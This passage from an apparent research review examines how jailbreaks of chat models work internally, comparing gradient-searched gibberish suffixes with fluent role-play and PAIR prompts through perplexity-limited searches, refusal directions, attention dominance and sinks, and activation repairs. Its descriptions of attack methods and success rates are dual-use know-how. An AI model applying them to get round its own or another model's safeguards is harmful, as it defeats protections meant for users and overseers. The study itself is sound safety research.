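Comparisons between attacks can have the same problem. Ball and colleagues build a "jailbreak vector" for each type of attack by averaging the difference in activations between requests with and without the jailbreak. They then test whether the vectors point in similar directions, and whether subtracting one attack's vector stops another attack. These are sensible tests for a shared route, but every vector may contain a component that represents compliance instead of refusal. Two attacks with nothing else in common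 would then have similar vectors, and subtracting either vector would push the model back towards refusing. To check for this, researchers could first remove each vector's component along the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with activations, and repeat both tests with what is left. If the gibberish and role-play vectors were still similar, and subtracting one still stopped the other attack, that would be much better evidence of a shared route.

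## Whether gibberish carries meaning, and whether it has to be gibberish

If the off-manifold account is right, gibberish suffixes should carry no meaning, and a search limited to probable text should succeed much less often. Researchers have tested both predictions, though many of the experiments use harmless gibberish instead of jailbreaks.

### Reading through noise

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for gibberish versions of ordinary texts. They shuffled a text's words and inserted exclamation marks. They then used a search much like GCG to swap tokens so that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, became more likely to produce the original text when asked to translate the gibberish. A word problem about starfish became a jumble of code fragments and odd words, with "starfish", "seastar" and "arms" still visible.

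They then gave the gibberish to five other models and asked questions about it in plain English. One set of questions was about invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory, and the other was 100 easy mathematics problems. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
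| Gibberish from the search | 80% | 54% |

With gibberish, the models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the mathematics. With shuffled words alone, they kept about 55% and 30% respectively, so the surviving words explain much of the result. The mathematics set is more informative because the scoring for the invented facts only checked for a keyword, which a model could copy from the jumble. On the mathematics problems, the search roughly doubled the accuracy that shuffled words gave.

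To see how the models did this, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how much the activation at the last position changed. Deleting tokens from the original text tended to change it most. The gibberish's activations also became more like those of the original text as the models read the question. The models seem to ignore most of the noise and use the question to work out how the remaining words fit together.

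This ability does not depend on chat training. Given eight worked examples in ordinary English, the base version of Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the gibberish problems and 87% of the originals. Pretraining therefore constrains what models do with at least some gibberish, which contradicts the literal version of the off-manifold account.

It is less clear that this applies to GCG suffixes. Duan and colleagues selected strings that preserved a text's meaning, whereas GCG selects strings that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Their strings also keep many of the original words, and the results were much worse when they excluded those words from the search. They have shown that models can recover meaning from noisy text, but not that a string without recognisable words has a meaning.

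Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, selected for behaviour, which is closer to what GCG does. They took an ordinary prompt $p^*$, collected 100 of the model's answers, and searched for another prompt $p$ that made the same answers probable. They measured the remaining difference as

$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\right],$$

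where $a$ is an answer to the original prompt. The difference is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability. For a request to describe how stars form, GPT-4's fluent guess at the original prompt scored 16.3 and a garbled "twin" scored 4.4. The garbled prompt was therefore the better substitute, although nobody would write it.

These twins also worked on other models. When Melamed and colleagues tested 100 twins made for Vicuna on other models, a GPT-4 judge gave the top rating for faithfulness to the prompt to 75 of Gemini Pro's answers, 62 of GPT-4's and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. An accident of Vicuna's weights should rarely have the same effect on another company's model, so the twins probably contain something that many models can interpret. People can read some of it too, because the search started from GPT-4's readable guess and often left the key words intact.

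### Between random tokens and prose

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG, with no readable starting point, to search for 20-token prompts that would each make a Llama 2 or Vicuna chat model write an exact target sentence. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful texts. The search succeeded for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences on the smaller Llama 2 and 66% on the smaller Vicuna.

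They call these prompts "LM Babel". Babel prompts are as improbable as random tokens, with an average log-perplexity of 11.7, against 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. But they are not entirely random. Cherepanova and Zou also estimated the conditional entropy,

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log p(y \mid x),$$

which measures how uncertain a token $Y$ is when the token before it, $X$, is known. It was 13.35 for random tokens, 13.08 for Babel and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, Babel is about a fifth of the way from random tokens to prose. The estimate is probably rough, since it comes from a small collection of short strings.

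Some of the structure is easy to recognise. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". "Wiki" never appeared in the target sentences, so the search must have found an association between the word and that style of writing. These words carry some meaning, but they are more like labels than instructions.

Babel prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of the successful ones, and removing punctuation broke 97% of the prompts for Llama 2. The off-manifold account predicts this fragility, but the test was demanding because the model had to reproduce a sentence exactly, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers. Melamed and colleagues found that random token replacements hurt their twins more than ordinary prompts. This supports the prediction, although the ordinary prompts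 did not come from a search.

The harmful sentences were no harder to obtain than the harmless ones. The smaller Llama 2 wrote 55% of them, compared with 40% of the Wikipedia sentences and 20% of the email sentences. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training may not extend to prompts so unlike its examples, which is close to the weaker version of the off-manifold account. But the harmful sentences were also fairly predictable, which makes them easier targets. More importantly, a Babel prompt contains no readable request for the model to refuse, so it might never trigger the refusal that a GCG jailbreak, which does contain one, has to overcome.

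### A separate pathway?

Even if a model gives the same answer to gibberish and to prose, it may process them differently. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested this on two small base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place is in. People wrote some of the prompts. Others were five-token strings from AutoPrompt, a gradient-based search that preceded GCG. The rest were vectors that matched no token.

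The larger model got 28.8% of the facts right with the human prompts and 46.1% with AutoPrompt's gibberish, although the gibberish had a perplexity about 75 times higher. Kervadec and colleagues also measured how much any two prompts activated the same units in the network, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different kinds. The units typical of human prompts responded mainly to ordinary words. In the smaller model, many of the units typical of AutoPrompt's gibberish responded to programming terms. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the models developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language by chance.

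This is good evidence for the off-manifold account's claim that gibberish produces unusual activations. It fits less well with the idea that behaviour on such activations is arbitrary, because the gibberish also worked on facts that the search had not used. The experiment did not include ordinary text that looks strange, such as real code or a list of keywords, so the pathway might handle code-like text in general. The overlap between kinds was higher in the larger model, and neither model had instruction tuning or safety training.

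Later work from the same group makes the pathway look less separate. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token gibberish prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, another base model, produce a particular continuation. They deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same, then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones.

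About a fifth of the tokens had no effect and were probably there only because the search required ten tokens. Others were fillers, which the researchers could not delete but could replace with any of hundreds of unrelated tokens. A third group were keywords, which had few substitutes, and these were often related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was the hardest to replace and usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. The researchers could often tell by eye which tokens mattered.

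Some of the same deletions and replacements had similar effects on natural text. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore suggest that gibberish prompts work through the ordinary way language models process strings. This is compatible with the low overlap in the earlier experiment, since a few keywords could lead to the right answer by activating different units than a full sentence does. But the finding about the last token may not apply to jailbreaks, because in a chat model the assistant-start tokens come between a GCG suffix and the answer, so the suffix's last token cannot form a pair with the answer's first word.

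### Translating attack suffixes

Some researchers have looked for meaning in actual jailbreak suffixes. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-13B paraphrase GCG prompts in readable English. One suffix contained fragments of words about laughing and mathematics. Vicuna paraphrased it as a request for a humorous approach using mathematical concepts, and Vicuna's answer to the original prompt promised mathematical equations "in a humorous way".

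A translating model could easily invent such a message. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, a 2024 paper on translating suffixes, the translator's instructions include the harmful goal, the desired opening of the reply, and encouragement to use its imagination. With those hints, a capable model could probably find a strategy in random characters. Giving the translator random strings would be a simple way to check.

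Ji and colleagues guard better against invention. They took the same harmful request with different suffixes and had Vicuna paraphrase each version. People recruited online read the answer to one of the original prompts and picked the paraphrase that matched it. Since every option contained the same request, only traces of the suffix could help them choose. The participants were right 74% of the time for paraphrases, 68% for summaries and 62% for versions with corrected spelling.

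With two options, as the main text describes, guessing would give 50%. But the worked examples for participants have three and four options, for which guessing would give 33% and 25%. If participants recognised the answer in a share $k$ of cases and otherwise guessed among $n$ options, their accuracy would be

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}.$$

An accuracy of 74% then means that they recognised the answer in 48% of cases if there were two options, or 65% if there were four. Either way, the suffixes affected the answers in some way that a paraphrase could capture. This contradicts the simplest off-manifold prediction, that there is nothing to decode.

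The researchers also sorted 100 paraphrases by strategy. The suffix became a request for a particular output format in 25 of them and a request involving code in 23. In others it became a request for a change of tone (17), a role-play (10) or an answer in another language (8). People use many of the same strategies in handwritten jailbreaks. The remaining 17 paraphrases left out the suffix, so Vicuna either detected no message in it or failed to express one.

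### Does the message cause the jailbreak?

A suffix could contain a message that affects the answer's style while something else about the suffix prevents the refusal. The last section's test was to write the message in plain English and see whether it still works. Ji and colleagues came close to running this test when they paraphrased prompts as a defence. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 100% to 12% on Vicuna, across 50 requests, and from 92% to zero on Llama 2.

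The same paraphrasing defence weakened fluent PAIR prompts less, cutting their success rate from 100% to 40% on Vicuna and from 86% to 48% on Llama 2. So the messages in GCG suffixes seem to explain only a small part of their success, while PAIR depends more on meaning that a paraphrase preserves. These results may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two attacks, because the defence paraphrases each prompt ten times and follows the majority, so a message that works a third of the time would usually count as a failure. Some paraphrases also leave out the suffix, so they are a poor test of its message.

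The result resembles what mismatched generalization predicts, a message that works in a strange form but not in plain English. But it also fits a revised off-manifold account in which the message is incidental. If the search kept a token related to mathematics by chance, that token could make the answer mathematical even if the refusal failed for another reason. Removing the tokens that carry the message, while keeping the rest of the suffix, would help separate these explanations. If the model still complied but its answer was no longer mathematical, the message would be incidental.

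*FlipJev* (2026) found a similar mismatch between a suffix's meaning and its effect in a model that makes decisions about documents. Its suffixes changed the decision on 122 of 264 new documents. With an added instruction about the document's boundary, they changed 155, although the instruction should have weakened the effect if the model were obeying a command in the suffix. The effect depended on particular words in a particular order, which suggests a fixed pattern rather than a request with a stable meaning. This may not apply to chat models, where the suffix has to overcome a refusal, but it shows that recognisable words can have an effect without working as an instruction.

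### Suffixes from harmless data

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, started from a known meaning instead of trying to recover one. They rewrote the answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, once as poems and once as structured lists of points. Without using any harmful examples, they then searched for one suffix that made a model answer any prompt as a poem, and another that made it answer in points.

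On Llama-2-7B, both suffixes produced the intended style roughly 87% of the time on new harmless prompts. But when tested on 520 harmful requests, the list suffix obtained harmful answers to 67.8% of them and the poem suffix to none. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the list suffix succeeded on 88.3% and the poem suffix on 66.8%.

A suffix can therefore jailbreak a model even when the search that produced it aimed only for a harmless style. The off-manifold account does not explain why the list suffix worked on Llama 2 and the poem suffix failed, since the same method produced both. The style clearly matters, possibly because a numbered answer leads directly into instructions, which would fit the competing objectives explanation.

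But the style alone is probably not enough. Some of the harmful prompts already include a plain-English request for step-by-step instructions, and Llama 2 normally refuses them. The suffix must therefore add something beyond a request for a list. It might express the style much more strongly than English, or its strange form might also interfere with refusal. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by ending the same 520 prompts with a plain-English request for a structured answer.

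Zhao and colleagues also ran their search on harmful examples and tried the resulting suffixes on harmless prompts. Some imposed a recognisable style, such as answers about basic programming or answers full of repetition. In an example from *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs*, a single suffix gave Llama 2's answers to four harmful questions the same format. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that not all their suffixes visibly changed the style of the answers. Either those suffixes contained no stylistic feature or the researchers failed to recognise it, and in practice it is hard to tell which.

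### Searching only among probable text

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* provides the most direct test of what happens to the attack when the search cannot use very improbable text. The researchers computed perplexity from counts of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. They limited the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens, setting the limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

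Ordinary GCG suffixes almost always failed this filter. The researchers then changed GCG to consider only swaps that would pass, and tested it with 300 harmful requests on each of ten open models. They did the same for PAIR and for a random search that changes tokens by trial and error and puts the suffix inside a handwritten template. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Attack | Without the limit | Under the limit |
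|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| Random search with a template | 89% | 82% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

GCG lost only about a seventh of its successes, which counts against the off-manifold account. GCG is the cleaner test of the two searches because the template probably contributes to the random search's success.

However, the limit applies only to pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a suffix can pass if each pair is plausible enough and still be gibberish to a reader. On Llama-2-7B, many of the pairs in GCG's new suffixes were typical of Reddit posts, which are natural but not always tidy text.

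The researchers tried two stricter tests on Llama-2-7B, using the random search and 50 requests. In one, they replaced the pair counts with Llama 2's own perplexity, which takes more context into account. The success rate was 62%, the same as under the original limit. Without any limit, it was 90%. The search needed about 4.5 times as much computation as with pair counts. In the other test, they kept the pair counts but tightened the limit so that only 95% of natural text would pass, and they struggled to get the success rate above 25%.

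The second test gives the off-manifold account some support, at least for this model. But any restriction leaves fewer strings to choose from, so success could fall even if improbable text isn't especially effective. Melamed and colleagues' results with harmless prompts are ambiguous for the same reason. When they penalised improbable text, the resulting prompt was a worse match for the original in 70% of comparisons. A useful control would be to forbid tokens at random until the search had equally few candidates. If success fell just as far, the smaller choice of strings would explain the drop without any effect from losing gibberish.

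The effect of the limit also differs between models. It reduced the random search's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search tended to choose common pairs of tokens even without the limit. The researchers suggest that Meta may have trained Llama 3.1 against such attacks, making it more robust to gibberish. If so, the best suffixes for that model were already closer to natural text without the limit.

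## What each kind of attack does inside the model

The wording of a suffix gives only indirect evidence about why it works. Researchers have also looked inside models to find which step fails between reading a harmful request and refusing it. Most studied only gibberish suffixes or only fluent jailbreaks, so comparing the two means combining results from different models and measurements.

### One suffix and the refusal direction

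Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied a gibberish adversarial suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Each time, they measured how closely the activation at the prompt's last token aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions.

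Any successful jailbreak should suppress refusal at the last token, so this result is little evidence of how the suffix works. Arditi and colleagues next examined attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and each weigh the earlier tokens differently. They picked the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. On plain harmful requests, these heads attend mostly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. A suffix may therefore work by drawing attention away from the harmful text that would normally trigger a refusal.

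Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one model. They also cite an earlier study which found that suffixes barely change how a model represents harmfulness. The two results conflict only if the model represents harmfulness and refusal as the same thing, and later work suggests that it doesn't.

### Where suffixes act

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied suffixes on a much larger scale. They used GCG to generate 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. They repeated the main tests on a Qwen model and a Llama model. Most of the Gemma suffixes jailbroke more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

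To find how the suffix influences the answer, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped one later group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, but only occasionally when they blocked the opening words of the answer.

The suffix does more through the assistant-start tokens than produce an agreeable opening, although the opening clearly helps. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with "Sure" and blocked the same route again, nearly all the attacks still failed. They then wrote a full affirmative opening into the reply, and for most suffixes, blocking the route still defeated over 60% of the attacks. These results fit Qi and colleagues' finding that training a model to recover from harmful openings weakened GCG but did not stop it.

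Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the assistant-start tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases, this made the failed attack succeed. The prompt did not change, so the information that produces the jailbreak must be largely present at those few tokens.

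### The dominance score

The next question is how strongly a suffix affects these tokens. In each layer, attention adds a vector $\mathbf{y}$ to the activation at the last assistant-start token. This vector is a sum of contributions $\mathbf{y}_i$ from the tokens of the prompt. Each contribution depends on the token's activation and on how much attention it receives. For a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues define the dominance score as

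$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{y}_i,\; \mathbf{y} \right\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2}.$$

This is the share of the total that comes from $T$, counting only the part of its contribution that lies along the direction of the total. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the request contributes $(1, 2)$ and the suffix contributes $(3, -2)$. The total is $(4, 0)$, so the request's share is $4/16 = 0.25$ and the suffix's share is $12/16 = 0.75$.

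Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests, averaging the score over the upper half of the layers. The six were GCG suffixes, random characters or words, irrelevant text such as a historical fact, formatting instructions, a forceful demand to begin with a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak that demands an affirmative start. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as any other kind. In some layers, they accounted for nearly all of what attention added, and the request contributed almost nothing.

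The handwritten jailbreak is the most useful comparison because it is fluent and sits in the same place as the GCG suffix. Position therefore can't explain the gap between them, as it might in a comparison with an ordinary role-play. But the difference may be one of degree. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe handwritten jailbreaks as strong hijackers too, and when they started the GCG search from one, dominance was higher at the outset.

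A successful attack must show low refusal, but it need not show high dominance. Dominance also seems to measure more than whether an attack succeeds. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's average dominance in one of the later layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests it could jailbreak. The relationship remained among only the attacks that the model had refused, so compliance cannot explain it. The correlation is only moderate, though, which leaves plenty of room for other causes.

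These results are some evidence against the off-manifold account. If suffixes worked through unrelated accidents, different suffixes should disrupt different steps, but these consistently relied on the same few tokens. Their unusually high dominance, however, suggests abnormal activations, as the account predicts. The consistency might also come from GCG itself, which searches for suffixes that change the first words of the answer and so is less likely to find ones that work by disrupting some other step.

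### Attention sinks

The dominance score measures how much influence a suffix has, but not what that influence does. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects that influence to refusal. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. Sinks are common in ordinary prompts, where they include the first token, punctuation and chat formatting tokens. The paper found that tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. These tokens push the activations of later tokens along the refusal direction, toward less refusal, and the small pushes add up over the layers.

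The researchers tested this by changing the influence of the sinks. Amplifying it raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These are the largest relative changes, not averages. A 276% increase would take a success rate of 10% to about 38%. Still, these interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation with dominance. The pattern held for several models and several suffix-based attacks.

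Punctuation marks often act as attention sinks, and GCG suffixes contain many of them. Sinks could help explain why removing punctuation stopped nearly all the gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou made for Llama 2 from working, although those prompts did not have to overcome a refusal. If so, gibberish exploits a normal feature of attention unusually heavily. This would also explain how a suffix can stop a model from refusing without damaging the rest of its answer.

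### What a role-play changes

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the point at which role-play interferes with refusal. They wrote four role-play prompts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. One casts the model as a military intelligence officer preparing a briefing. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. For the stop-sign question, the harmless version might be "What tools do I need to put up a stop sign?" Across four open models and two sets of requests, refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

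They then measured how well the model's activations distinguished the harmful requests from their harmless partners. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the average activation for plain harmful requests minus the average for their partners, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the same difference when both are inside the role-play. The score

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}$$

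is 1 if the role-play leaves the original difference at full strength and 0 if none of it remains in the original direction. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated it separately at the tokens of the request and at the assistant-start tokens. The table shows the results for requests that the model refused when they were plain, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
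|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | No cases | 0.07 | No cases |

At the request tokens, the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong whether or not the role-play worked. At the assistant-start tokens, it nearly disappeared when the role-play worked and was two to three times as strong when the model still refused. Most of the drop came from the difference shrinking, though its direction also changed. The second set of requests showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores.

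Some of the groups of requests that the model still refused were very small. With one role-play, Llama still refused only four requests. But the gap between the groups remained when the researchers excluded every role-play with fewer than 20 refusals and measured both groups against a common reference.

The natural reading is that the model registers the harm but passes too little of that information to the point where it starts its answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, but they say they have not identified how any transfer takes place.

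### What token order guarantees

It would be tempting to repeat the measurement on a GCG prompt and ask whether the harm signal at the request survives there too. It must. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so if a suffix $s_1, \dots, s_m$ follows a request $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the activations at the request are

$$\mathbf{h}_i(t_1, \dots, t_n, s_1, \dots, s_m) = \mathbf{h}_i(t_1, \dots, t_n) \quad \text{for } i \le n$$

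in every layer. The model processes "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" in exactly the same way whether a suffix follows it or not. An intact harm signal at these tokens is a consequence of the architecture and not evidence about how the suffix works.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) makes this point about a related attack, which writes "Sure, here is" into the start of the model's reply. On one small Qwen model, the attack reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the prompt still rated the requests as harmful. The attack could not have changed that rating, because it adds text only after that token, but the result does show that the model had a strong harm signal there and answered anyway.

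Text that a role-play puts before the request can change how the model reads the request. If the stop-sign question comes after a story about a retired road worker, the activations at "stop sign" may reflect the story. In the prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues used, the persona and scenario came before the request, so they could have removed the harm signal from it but mostly did not. The final instructions came after the request and, as the researchers acknowledge, could not have affected the signal there. The preserved signal is therefore evidence about the effect of the persona and scenario, but not of the final instructions.

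To compare fluent attacks fairly with GCG, researchers should look at tokens that both can affect, such as the assistant-start tokens. They could also place the fluent text after the request, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with their handwritten jailbreak.

### Taking the role-play apart

Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and final instructions to see which parts of the role-play matter. On three of the models, an average of 13.9% of plain requests got a harmful answer. Adding only the persona raised this to 17.7%, only the scenario to 19.3%, and only the instructions to 26.4%. Adding all three raised it to 80.2%, compared with the roughly 36% expected if the effects simply added up.

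The parts therefore depend heavily on each other. The scenario and instructions alone reached 65.8%, so the persona was not essential. The scores are imprecise because the judge marked about 16% of responses in the full experiment as uncertain. But adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, still had a large effect even when the researchers made worst-case assumptions about the uncertain responses.

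They also tried to reverse the attack inside the model. In this "repair", they added $\mathbf{r} - \boldsymbol{\delta}$, the difference that the role-play had removed, to the activations at the assistant-start tokens in one layer. With the best settings, this restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. In the opposite test, they weakened or reversed the original difference on plain harmful requests, and the model no longer refused up to 96.8% of them. Changing the activations at these tokens can therefore change whether the model refuses, even if the prompt stays the same.

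These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the directions and to test them. The repair also did not always work. On Qwen3, it raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points for one role-play and only 0.2 points for another.

A later test used requests that had not been used to find the directions, though many had appeared in earlier stages of the project. The researchers left the scenario in the prompt but moved the assistant-start activations towards their average value when the scenario was absent. Harmful answers fell by 54.5 percentage points on Llama and 71.7 on Gemma, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

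If role-play works through competing objectives, weakening the scenario's influence should bring refusal back, and it did. But the intervention also made Gemma refuse most harmless requests, so it may push the model towards refusal whatever the request. The result fits competing objectives but does not rule out mismatched generalization.

On Llama, the researchers narrowed the effect down further by copying the outputs of just three attention heads in one middle layer from a run without the scenario into a run with it. This cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, and random groups of heads did not have the same effect. Copying the outputs in the other direction raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the scenario probably acts only partly through these heads.

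The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. When they copied the heads' outputs from a prompt that asked the model to carry out an activity into one that asked for analysis, harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. But copying the outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the results. The heads clearly affect the model's answers, but it is unclear what they represent.

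The main comparison also has a flaw. For Llama and Qwen, the plain requests included the system message "You are a helpful assistant" but the role-play prompts did not, so the missing message could account for some of the change. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Gemma's format does not allow a system message, so neither of its conditions had one, and it showed the same pattern. The experiment with the eight combinations also kept the system message constant. Still, the flaw makes the exact figures for Llama and Qwen less certain.

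### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A role-play could weaken refusal while preserving harm information only if the two are at least partly separate inside the model. Zhao and colleagues tested for this separation by comparing the refusal direction with the harmfulness direction, which they read at the end of the user's instruction. Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request can make the model refuse it, so refusal alone cannot distinguish the two directions.

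They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The first result is stronger because a harmfulness direction that only encouraged words of refusal should not have produced "Certainly". The second is ambiguous because "No" is the right answer for a harmless request but also sounds like a refusal. The refusal direction might have left the model's judgment unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or it might just have made "No" more likely. They could have removed the ambiguity by reversing the question, so that "No" meant harmful.

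*LLM-VA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, also supports the separation, finding that the directions for whether to answer and whether the input is safe were nearly at right angles. The separation seems to depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the later layers. Researchers who look only at the middle layers could easily mistake them for one signal.

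Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed refusal, but that the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. They used this signal to build a detector, which identified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. So Qwen2 usually still represented the persuasive request as harmful. In the stop-sign example, the model may still represent the request as harmful even if the user claims to work for the council. But the 25% of prompts that the detector missed may well have succeeded because the model represented the request as harmless.

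Chua and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: the role-play "Do Anything Now", PAIR, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. The table shows how strongly each signal appeared in successful attacks, first while the model read the prompt and then while it wrote the answer.

| Attack | Harmfulness, reading | Refusal, reading | Both signals, answering |
|---|---|---|---|
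| "Do Anything Now" | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The role-play result agrees with that of Chowdhury and colleagues, even though the two studies used different prompts and measurements. PAIR shows the opposite pattern, although its prompts are also fluent, so fluent jailbreaks do not all seem to work the same way. PAIR's result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

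PAIR may suppress the harmfulness signal because rewriting can make the request look less harmful. The model would then be failing to detect the harm, more than detecting it and complying anyway. It is less clear why persuasion left that signal intact in most of the cases from Zhao and colleagues, since PAIR uses some of the same techniques. The two studies used different models and measured the signal differently, which may fully explain the disagreement.

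Both signals return during the answer, which suggests that the model detects harmful text as it writes it, but too late to stop. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drift towards the harmful region during answers. Chua and colleagues may overstate how strongly the signals return, because they measured each kind of prompt at the answer token where its signal peaked.

### Do the two routes meet?

A GCG suffix and a role-play both change the model's activations at the assistant-start tokens. The architecture nearly guarantees this. The model calculates the first word of its answer from the activation at the last of these tokens, so any prompt that changes the first word must change that activation. Two attacks would share this effect even if they exploited different weaknesses.

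The blocking experiment for GCG is more informative than the shared location. Later words of an answer can attend to the suffix directly, so the attack could have worked without the assistant-start tokens once the researchers had supplied the opening words, but it mostly failed. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that editing these tokens can restore refusal under role-play, but they did not run a comparable test of whether the role-play needs to act through them.

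The two attacks could also have the same effect at these tokens. GCG suffixes greatly reduce the request's contribution. If a role-play did the same, harmful and harmless requests would look more alike at the assistant-start tokens, as Chowdhury and colleagues found. But a role-play could also produce this result by changing how the model uses the request, even if the tokens still attend to it. The available measurements cannot distinguish these possibilities because Chowdhury and colleagues did not calculate how much the request contributed.

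Only a few studies apply one measure to both kinds of attack in the same model. The dominance scores cover GCG and a fluent suffix, but not a role-play or persuasive prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. For suffixes, their measure depends on where the instruction is taken to end, because the signal can change at the last token of the suffix but not at the last word of the request, which comes before the suffix. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, but that analysis covered only one suffix and did not measure harmfulness separately.

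In *JailbreakLens*, the broadest comparison, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. The attacks included GCG, PAIR and DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes. They trained probes on the last token's activation to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, then applied the same probes to successful jailbreaks. They also converted each layer's activations into the words those activations made most likely.

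On Llama 2 7B, DeepInception looked like a safe prompt in every layer, and no words of refusal appeared. For a GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words, with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers. For a PAIR example, words of refusal were still more likely in the final layer. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction stays active under PAIR, and suggests that some PAIR prompts succeed only after the answer has begun.

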